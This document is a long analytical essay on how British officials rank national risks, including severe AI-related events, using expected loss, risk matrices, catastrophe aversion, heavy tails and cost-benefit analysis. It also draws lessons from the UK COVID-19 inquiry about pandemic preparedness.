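Company reports also cover one firm at a time, so like the AI RMF, they fall short of what a national register needs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* partly addressed this with a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. No such assessment yet covers the banks, hospitals and utilities through which a company's problem would spread to the rest of the country.

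For a register, the most important part of METR's October judgement is the reason behind it. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the estimate holds only while that remains true. The report described models that existed in July 2026, but a British official scoring a non-malicious risk has to give a number that covers the next five years.

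## Comparing rare severe events with frequent harms

Once officials have written their scenarios and attached rough probabilities, they have to decide which risks matter most. The order depends on the ranking rule as well as on the numbers. Take three invented risks to a country the size of Britain:

| Risk | What happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 200 people die every year, one at a time | 200 |
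| Event B | 0.5% chance each year of killing 100,000 people | 500 |
| Event C | 0.03% chance each year of killing 10 million people | 3,000 |

Harm A could be deaths from mistakes in medical software. Event B could be an AI-assisted attack that cuts off power for weeks in winter, and Event C could be a pandemic engineered with AI's help.

### Expected loss

Ranking by expected loss puts C first, then B, then A. The main argument for this rule is that every death counts equally, whether the person dies alone or with a million others. The rule also puts frequent and rare harms on one scale. Baum, who recommended it to NIST, noted that people already use it in engineering, cybersecurity and public health.

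C's place in the ranking depends on its annual chance, which is the number people know least about. If that chance is 0.004 per cent, C's expected loss is 400 deaths a year and it falls behind B. At 0.001 per cent it falls behind A as well. Estimates for severe AI events can easily be wrong by that much, since the low and high estimates from the loss-of-control event tree differed by a factor of 540. An honest planner would give C a range of places, which might cover the whole ranking.

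Elected governments also find it hard to act on expected loss. There is a 95 per cent chance that neither B nor C will happen in the next ten years, so a minister who moves money from A to C will almost certainly have extra deaths to explain and no visible success, even if the decision was right.

### What a risk matrix does to the same numbers

A risk matrix is a grid that places each risk by likelihood band and impact band. In Britain, officials would assess B and C over five years, because both are accidents. B has a chance of about 2.5 per cent and would score 3 for likelihood, while C has a chance of 0.15 per cent and would score 1. Both would get the top impact score, 5. B therefore ranks above C, although C's expected loss is six times as large. Some organisations multiply the two scores, which would give B 15 and C 5.

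Harm A would not appear in the register, since no single death from it is a national emergency. The departments that deal with it have their own budgets and targets, so nobody using the register would compare it with B or C.

Most of the distortion comes from the impact scale, which stops at 5 however many people die. In the UK government's guide to the 2026 register, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the same square because both are rated catastrophic and given a 5–25 per cent chance. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Officials may have good reasons for both scores, but a reader cannot tell from the square which event would be worse, or by how much.

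The risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under a tenth. If severe events are less likely than mild ones, ranking with a matrix can be worse than ranking at random, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof.

Suppose officials use a simple grid in which likelihood is high above 50 per cent and impact is high above 500 deaths. They rate a hazard "medium" if it is high on one scale and "low" if it is high on neither.

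| Hazard | Chance | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 65% | 100 | Medium | 65 |
| In between | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |
| Rare and severe | 10% | 650 | Medium | 65 |

Cox shows that a risk matrix can give the largest of three risks the lowest rating, whereas a random ranking would put it first a third of the time. This can happen when severe events are rarer than mild ones, which tends to be true of national risks. Small floods, for example, are more common than huge ones. A finer grid makes fewer mistakes, so Cox's result does not mean that every matrix ranks risks this badly.

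Britain could fix much of this problem fairly easily. Each boundary between its likelihood bands is five times the one before: 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. If the impact bands also rose by a factor of five, and more were added at the top, the sum of the two scores would roughly track expected loss. Suppose band 5 ran from 1,000 to 5,000 deaths, band 6 from 5,000 to 25,000, and so on. B would score 7 for impact and C would score 10. Adding their likelihood scores would give totals of 10 for B and 11 for C, so C would rank first.

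The repair is unnecessary for some purposes. If officials only want to know which emergencies need a plan, B and C both need one. Their order hardly matters then, but it matters a lot if somebody uses the grid to divide a budget.

### Catastrophe aversion

Many people feel that 100,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 100,000 deaths spread over many accidents. This is catastrophe aversion, and a planner can build it into a ranking by raising the number of deaths to a power:

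Score = probability × (deaths)^*a*

For Harm A, the number of deaths each year replaces the probability, and each event causes one death. When the exponent *a* is 1, the score equals the expected loss. The higher *a* is, the more weight the score gives to large events.

| Exponent | Harm A | Event B | Event C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 50 | about 119 | A, C, B |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 3,000 | C, B, A |
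| 1.2 | 200 | 5,000 | about 75,000 | C, B, A |

An exponent of 1.2 makes each death in Event C count as much as 25 deaths in Harm A, and an exponent of 0.8 reverses that ratio. Anyone choosing an exponent should look at these ratios first, because an adjustment that sounds modest can have a large effect.

The best argument for an exponent above 1 is that very large disasters do damage that a death count misses. Ten million deaths could overwhelm hospitals, empty whole professions and leave a government unable to function, and many survivors might die as a result. But a planner can count those later losses directly as part of the impact, and adding an exponent as well would count them twice.

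One objection to catastrophe aversion is that each death matters equally. A person who dies from a software error loses as much as a person who dies in a pandemic. Yet a government with an exponent of 1.2 would let 20 people die in separate incidents to prevent one expected death in Event C, and it seems hard to justify that choice to the families of those 20.

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risk fairly. For example, a planner might have two ways to assign a dangerous job to two workers. Under the first plan, a named worker is certain to die and the other is safe. Under the second, fairer plan, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the fairer plan carries a 25 per cent chance that both die. If harm is measured by raising the number of deaths to the power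 1.2, the expected harm is 1 under the unfair plan and about 1.07 under the fairer one, so a catastrophe-averse planner would choose the unfair plan.

The person who wrote to NIST in 2022 wanted both priority for rare disasters and protection for people who bear more than their share of the harm. No exponent on the number of deaths can provide both, because that number doesn't show who died. Planners have to account for the distribution of harm separately, for instance by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people.

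### Curves of frequency against deaths

Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants often avoid a single score. They plot a frequency–number curve, which gives, for each number of deaths, how often they expect an event that kills at least that many people. The three invented risks together would look like this:

| Deaths in one event | Expected events a year |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | about 200 |
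| 2 or more | 0.0053 (once in about 190 years) |
| More than 100,000 | 0.0003 (once in about 3,300 years) |

A regulator then draws a limit on the same graph. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. To extend a limit like this to bigger accidents, the regulator has to choose a slope. If the tolerated frequency falls tenfold whenever deaths rise tenfold, the line reflects no catastrophe aversion. Dutch planners have used a steeper line, on which the frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, equivalent to an exponent of 2.

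The curve has a clear advantage over a single reasonable worst-case scenario because it shows the extremes, but it is less useful for ranking risks. A plant that exceeds the limit at one point can have a lower expected death toll than one that stays just below it everywhere. Regulators also usually set these limits for one site at a time, so many small risks can add up to a large national one.

### Heavy tails

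Event C accounts for 81 per cent of the expected deaths in the example, although it would happen about once in 3,300 years. This is a heavy tail, a pattern of losses in which the few largest events account for much of the total. Economists often call it a fat tail.

Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, illustrate the difference with American hurricanes. A normal distribution, or bell curve, fitted to the damage implied that only one storm in a hundred would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 had done so. Hurricane Patricia in 2015 set the record for lowest central pressure by only about 1 per cent, whereas Katrina, the most damaging storm since 1980, cost 10 per cent more than the next, which cost 44 per cent more than the third. With a heavy tail, the worst event so far is a poor guide to how bad the next record will be, which matters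 for planners who base their scenarios on past emergencies.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) extends this idea to cases where the expected loss is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Planners have only limited data from which to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and that extra uncertainty makes the tail of their forecast heavier. In the standard economic model, each further loss also does more harm as people get poorer, and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite. More data does not solve the problem, because nearly all of it will describe ordinary outcomes.

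Weitzman did not think that governments should spend infinite sums. A planner can make the sum finite by assuming a limit on how bad things can get, but the sum then depends heavily on that limit, and nobody knows where to set it. His main practical complaint was about analysts who set small, uncertain probabilities to exactly zero.

Weitzman's paper includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of nightmare scenarios that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change. He was more concerned about climate change than the others, but admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He had more specific reasons to worry less about asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations, but there is no similar evidence to reassure us about advanced AI.

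William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but doubted that its conditions are common. In a simplified version, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, assumed that the probability of consumption close to some very low level *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*. A smaller *k* means a heavier tail. If *r* measures how strongly people dislike losses, the expected loss is finite whenever

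*k* + 2 > *r*

A heavy tail alone does not make the result infinite. The result is finite with *k* = 1.5 and *r* = 2.5, but infinite with *k* = 1 and *r* = 3.5. Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to assume unlimited harm, because that implies the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. Anthoff and Tol tested the theorem using estimates of climate damage from three widely used models. Two did not support it, but the third did when it gave enough weight to the distant future.

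The death toll cannot exceed the world's population, but the rarest, most severe events can still matter a great deal. Suppose that every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times less likely. Each tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, then adds the same number of expected deaths. A planner who considered only events killing between 1,000 and 10 million people would miss about 42 per cent of the expected deaths from events killing between 1,000 and 8 billion.

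Nordhaus uses building codes for earthquakes to illustrate a useful check on whether an analysis includes sufficiently rare events. The analyst repeats the calculation with lower and lower probability cut-offs to see whether the answer settles. In the invented case, a planner who ignored anything with less than a 1 per cent annual chance would count 200 expected deaths. The total rises to 700 with a cut-off of 0.1 per cent, and to 3,700 with one of 0.01 per cent. Because the total is still rising steeply, it would be a mistake to stop there without looking for anything worse. British officials could apply the same check before they exclude the "highly unlikely extremes" from a scenario.

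### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All of these methods need probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks what regulators should do without them. He uses AI as one example, and doubts that anybody has a basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

One possible answer is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a simple case from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option one pays $100 or gets you shot, and option two pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, option two looks better.

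A government that applied maximin to the three risks would concentrate on Event C, whatever its probability. If someone then described an Event D that killed everyone, the government would have to concentrate on D instead. Gardiner avoids this by limiting the rule. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner would apply it only where people have no reliable probabilities, would lose little by being cautious, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. The threat must also be realistic.

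The condition about losing little is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would also mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income. In another of his examples, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it. Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow such a rule, but Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that people know the odds.

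A further problem with stronger versions of the precautionary principle, under which regulators act before anyone has shown that harm is likely, is that forgoing a technology also carries risks. A country that restricted AI to prevent an engineered pandemic might lose a tool for detecting a natural one. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) calls the strong version "literally paralyzing" because it forbids action and inaction alike. Yet *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends precautions against truly catastrophic harm, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate its expected value, and partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and whose benefits come much later.

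Complete ignorance is rare, and regulators can often at least say that a probability lies within some range. In such cases, Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis. Suppose a programme costing £600 million a year would halve the chance of Event C, and the government is willing to spend £2 million to save a life. If the 0.03 per cent estimate is right, the programme saves 1,500 expected lives a year at £400,000 each. It would still break even if the true chance were 0.006 per cent. Officials then only have to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

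### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A common objection to setting budgets by expected loss is that very improbable disasters could take all the money. Expected loss is probability multiplied by harm, so a large enough disaster has a large expected loss however small its chance, and whoever describes the most extreme disaster gets the funding. Philosophers call the willingness to follow the arithmetic even in these cases "fanaticism".

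People had this argument about particle accelerators, which some feared might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) values the loss by multiplying $5 million per life by the world's population. With nearly seven billion people alive at the time, that comes to about $34 quadrillion. Avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of that loss would be worth $34 billion, and avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance would be worth $34 million. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had used a lower value of life for very small risks, which reduces such figures. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however small the risk of death.

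The objection is weaker than it sounds if planners count only people alive today. An event that killed all 8 billion of them would need an annual chance of at least 1 in 40 million to match the 200 expected deaths from Harm A. A one-in-a-trillion chance is far below that. The objection becomes serious if planners also count the people who would never be born after an extinction. There could be trillions of them, in which case almost any chance of extinction would outweigh almost any present harm.

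Some people would ignore any risk whose probability is below a certain level. That level is hard to choose, and the result also depends on how finely planners divide up their scenarios. A 1 in 10,000 risk is above a cut-off of one in a million. If a planner splits it into a thousand scenarios of 1 in 10 million each, every scenario falls below the cut-off and the whole risk is ignored, although its total probability is the same. Anyone who uses a cut-off should apply it to the combined probability of similar events.

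A risk can be worth taking without being negligible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which is also about an accelerator, considers requiring the annual chance of catastrophe to be far below 1 in 10¹⁵, but concedes that cost-benefit analysis might show this to be too strict. Even if an experiment's benefits justify its risk, the people exposed to it may still want to be asked.

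Very small probability estimates deserve suspicion. If a calculation gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is far larger. This is a reason not to treat such a figure as proof of safety, and also not to fund work on an invented scenario just because someone has assigned it a probability.

The objection to acting on tiny probabilities often does not apply to severe AI events. Biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, and AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar outcome. Sceptics may well think these estimates are too high, but that is a disagreement about evidence. A planner can take a 0.3 per cent annual risk seriously without giving unusual weight to tiny probabilities.

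### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's costs and benefits in money and compares them. Governments already use it for road safety and pollution. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that it supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do, even if future generations are given no weight.

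"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, it puts the combined risk at about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over the next decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

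They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume that it would cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. At least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
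2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life starts at $7 million. Economists derive such values from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

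Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose pessimistic figures. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk (which they find more realistic), the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive.

The weakest part is the 0.1-point reduction, because Shulman and Thornley offer it as a plausible judgement without deriving it from evidence about the measures. On their strictest figures, the package would fail if the true reduction were less than about 0.06 points. The result also depends on the value assigned to life. Health systems often use lower values, and when Shulman and Thornley value a year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefit falls to $412 billion and the package barely passes. At $50,000 the package would fail, though they believe many of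 the individual measures would still be worthwhile.

AI is also a small part of the package. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but most of the money goes on defences against pandemics, so a good result for the whole package is weak evidence for the AI part. On their strict figures, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction, but someone still has to show that the spending would achieve it.

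Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, could cite the enormous number of possible future people to justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots", because voters would not accept deep cuts to pensions and medical care for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much without requiring such sacrifices.

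Other economists have reached larger figures for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's national income in response to a 0.3 per cent risk of death. Jones's main case assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction within about a decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Even so, Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years.

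Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs, when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If spending is five times less effective than in the main case, the best amount falls from 15.8 per cent to zero.

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to make a good outcome from AI certain, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A finance ministry also needs to know how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, which this figure does not measure.

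### The size of a risk and what more money buys

The biggest risk is not always the best place to spend the next pound. Suppose that a government has £100 million a year to spend on one of the three risks, and that its advisers estimate the following:

| Risk | Expected deaths a year | Share of the risk that £100 million removes | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 200 | 10% | 20 | £5 million |
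| Event B | 500 | 20% | 100 | £1 million |
| Event C | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 | £6.7 million |

Event C is by far the largest risk, but spending to reduce it is the worst use of the money. Spending on B is the best use, perhaps because hospitals lack backup generators and could install them quickly. Once they have done so, another £100 million spent on B might save only ten more lives, and A would become the better choice. If researchers then found a safeguard that removed 5 per cent of the risk from C, it would save 150 lives a year and become the best option. Research into a risk may therefore deserve funding even when nobody knows how to reduce that risk.

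Nordhaus makes a related point about the dismal theorem, which ranks dangers without considering any policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. A measure against severe AI risks also has to compete with other uses of the money. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review in which the median disaster-reduction measure returned about four times its cost, so breaking even is a weak reason to fund a measure.

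Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company's best level of spending on information security is never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss, because the last of the vulnerability is the most expensive to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. For the hypothetical £50 billion event with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance, the limit is about £18 million a year if the company counts everybody's losses. If it counts only the £1 billion it could lose itself, the limit is less than £400,000 a year.

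Even a list of measures ranked by lives saved per pound can mislead when the measures overlap. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list until the money runs out can give a worse result than choosing the best combination. Suppose three measures cost the same and the government can afford two. Backup generators for hospitals would save 100 lives a year, emergency power from mobile units would save 90, and better checks on medical software would save 40. The generators and the mobile units rank highest, but both protect the same patients in the same power cut, so together they might save only 110 lives a year. The generators and the software checks would save 140.

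## What pandemic preparedness shows

The anonymous commenter who wrote to NIST in 2022 used COVID-19 to argue that rare AI disasters deserve priority. Britain is a good test of the comparison because its officials had already given pandemics priority. Influenza had been near the top of the national risk assessment for years, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

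Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK COVID-19 inquiry, found in its first report, *Module 1* (2024), that Britain had been "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency" and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

### The gap between two scenarios

Before 2020, officials had only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic, and a new disease other than influenza, which they expected to stay small.

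| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths | 200 deaths |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths | 101 to 1,000 deaths |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths | 200 deaths |

By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19. That is over a thousand times the toll in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, but just over a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario. Officials had imagined a much deadlier disaster than COVID-19, but not that a disease other than influenza could spread as widely.

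The omission mattered because planners prepared differently for each scenario. For influenza, they assumed that half the population would fall ill and prepared to cope with the consequences. For an emerging disease, the 2019 assessors assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Nobody prepared to trace contacts during a pandemic, so Britain had no system to scale up when it needed one.

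The small scenario came from SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, killed 774 people worldwide and caused no deaths in Britain. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that another emerging disease was "likely", but that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The department then based its scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett called a significant error. The finished assessment gave a figure of 200 deaths and did not indicate that the experts had declined to give one.

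The assessments were also wrong about what plans existed. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, one of which described its plan as an internal document. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach to the inquiry. She said that nobody can plan for everything, so officials tried to identify capabilities that the country could adapt to whatever happened. This is reasonable, but a country can only adapt capabilities it already has. She also said that the unit lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. This is less convincing, since just one more scenario, for a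 coronavirus that spread like influenza, would have exposed the lack of a system for testing and tracing.

Several witnesses and government departments described the pandemic as a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this. SARS had already shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries, and in 2015 a related virus, MERS, had caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals. Hallett accepted that no government can foresee everything, but governments could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic without predicting this particular virus or its date. Ministers would find this defence even harder to use after a loss of control over AI, because the science department's risk register already includes that risk.

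### Planning for the dead

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that officials had assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and had not considered how to prevent it. He called this a failure of "doctrine". Officials had deliberately left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. That is a fair reason not to subtract a guess at the lives saved from the scenario's 820,000 deaths. But the omission meant that the assessment gave nobody a reason to ask which measures could reduce the number of deaths, or what equipment and staff those measures would need.

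Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with the criticism. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but were right to have a practical plan for when everything else failed.

In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies, but only "variably" for preventing them. He raised the problem twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 a board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting decisions about prevention would be admirable, but did not want this to reduce "the agility of the document".

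Officials had not considered mass restrictions in advance, so they had not considered the harm that restrictions might do. In April 2022, two years after the first lockdown, a government board noted that there was still no full risk assessment of such measures. Lockdown had contributed to a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

Risk registers achieved little in two of the devolved governments. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018/19 register that the health and care system might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The warning was accurate, but the department did too little about it, and the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources. In Wales, the scores in the register suggested that the government had become better at limiting the impact of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh government's most senior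 official, later conceded that the entries had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

Hallett recommended a new method of risk assessment, in which officials would:

- assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case;
- consider how to prevent or limit an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences;
- analyse how several risks could combine to make an emergency worse;
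- include long-term risks and their interaction with sudden ones;
- assess the effect of each risk on vulnerable people;
- take account of what the country is actually able to do.

The last item would make a risk score reflect a country's ability to respond. Hallett wanted officials to identify a risk, build the capabilities to deal with it, and then recalculate the risk with those capabilities in place. For example, if mass testing could halve the deaths in the influenza scenario, it would also halve the expected loss, and the assessment would show what the testing system was worth. An assessment that leaves out the response gives a country the same score whether or not it has a testing system.

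Hallett also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method in 2021, that likelihood should carry less weight. This is good advice for deciding which emergencies need a plan, but not for dividing a budget, because the most extreme scenario would then always come first. Britain's experience with COVID-19 does not strongly support the advice either, because officials had described pandemics too narrowly rather than neglected them as too unlikely.

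### A week late

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covers politicians' decisions once the virus was spreading. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of all four UK governments as a repeated case of "too little, too late".

By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. It also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

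A week's delay matters so much because an epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many. The figure of 23,000 is a model's estimate, and it depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour without a legal order.

The delay in March was partly due to ignorance, because Britain had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread and the health department gave misleading assurances. The inquiry found that the widespread belief in the country's readiness made matters worse, so Britain's reputation for being prepared may have slowed its response.

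Ignorance explains much less of what happened in the autumn, when governments had more data and explicit advice. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not impose a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks of restrictions after hearing that six were necessary. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, and cases there rose more gradually, so it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Better surveillance would have helped in March, but by October the bigger problem was that governments had not decided in advance what they would do when cases rose.

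### What Britain has changed

Officials began to correct the risk assessment before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported. In 2022 they replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario and raised the estimated likelihood (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Official plans now cover all five routes by which infections spread, including breathing, contact and insect bites. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced a 2011 influenza strategy that ministers had virtually abandoned as soon as COVID-19 arrived.

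The government also rehearsed its response in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, which involved all four nations. A full report is due in winter 2026. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published in July, reports that a "red team", whose job is to find weaknesses, challenged the government's assessment of its own ability to respond to emergencies across 23 capabilities. It also reports that officials used Pegasus to test a tool that estimates how many people a given emergency would hit disproportionately.

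They have been slower to change the method itself. The Cabinet Office is still reviewing how to include multiple scenarios and will apply the results from 2027. That is three years after Hallett's report and 17 years after an official review of the swine flu pandemic raised concerns about reasonable worst cases. The pandemic scenario in the 2025 register still left out the response. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* describes that scenario as an "unmitigated" pandemic with 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million people in hospital.

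The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is the UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) first comparison of health emergencies. It goes further by giving influenza and a new coronavirus separate pandemic scenarios, which planners lacked in 2019. For the coronavirus, UKHSA assumes 100,000 deaths in the first year and a vaccine that takes about three months to develop and begin to distribute. In the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain approved its first vaccine in December 2020, about a year after doctors in Wuhan detected the disease. Faster vaccine development is a sensible goal, but a worst-case scenario should include the possibility that this goal is not met.

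Ministers rejected two of Hallett's proposals about who should be in charge. Hallett wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each whole-system emergency. The UK government (2025) kept that system but made the Cabinet Office a joint leader for the largest emergencies. It also declined to set up an independent statutory body for preparedness, which Hallett had called the most important recommendation (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

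### The price of a pandemic and the price of preparing

Unlike severe AI events, pandemics have happened often enough to estimate roughly how frequent they are. Hallett's report lists major outbreaks since 1889, three of which killed more than 100,000 people in Britain: the "Russian flu" that began in 1889, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. Three in the 138 years to 2026 is about 2.2 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over five years, which falls within the register's band of 5–25 per cent. In 2021, Marani and colleagues used four centuries of epidemics to reach a similar estimate of about 2 per cent a year for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

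Even this record includes only three events, so the annual chance is very uncertain, with the usual 95 per cent range running from about 0.4 to 6 per cent. Starting the count in a pandemic year pushes the estimate up a little. The chance may also be rising, because cities are growing, people travel more, and farming and development bring people into closer contact with wild animals.

Officials need a cost to turn the frequency into an expected loss. If the government values a life at £2 million, 225,000 deaths amount to £450 billion before any economic damage. UKHSA puts the economic cost of its influenza scenario, in which 33.5 million people fall ill, at £1.9 trillion. The register's likelihood of 5–25 per cent over five years is equivalent to 1–5.6 per cent a year.

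| Pandemic | Chance each year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-scale, counting deaths only | 2.2% | £450 billion | £10 billion |
| Influenza worst case, low end of band | 1% | £1.9 trillion | £19 billion |
| Influenza worst case, high end of band | 5.6% | £1.9 trillion | £106 billion |

The influenza scenario's two figures, 840,000 deaths in Britain and a 5–25 per cent chance within five years, are probably too high. No pandemic since 1889 has killed close to that many people in Britain, and the 1918 influenza would have killed fewer than half as many even after adjusting for population growth. The probability is believable for a pandemic of some kind, but it looks high for one this severe.

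The UK government has committed around £1 billion to health protection, including vaccines, disease surveillance and the ability to test the whole population, according to *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. If the government spent it all in one year, the money would pay for itself by preventing a tenth of that year's expected loss from a COVID-scale pandemic, counting only deaths. If the spending were spread evenly over four years, it would need to prevent only a fortieth of each year's expected loss. Not all of the money would buy new protection, because the government intends it to "maintain and improve" capabilities, some of which already exist.

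The inquiry's finding about the first lockdown gives another way to judge the price. If better preparation did nothing except let ministers act a week earlier, and this saved 23,000 lives in each COVID-scale pandemic, it would save about 500 lives a year on average. At £2 million a life, that is worth about £1 billion a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of the restrictions, which could be higher or lower if they began sooner.

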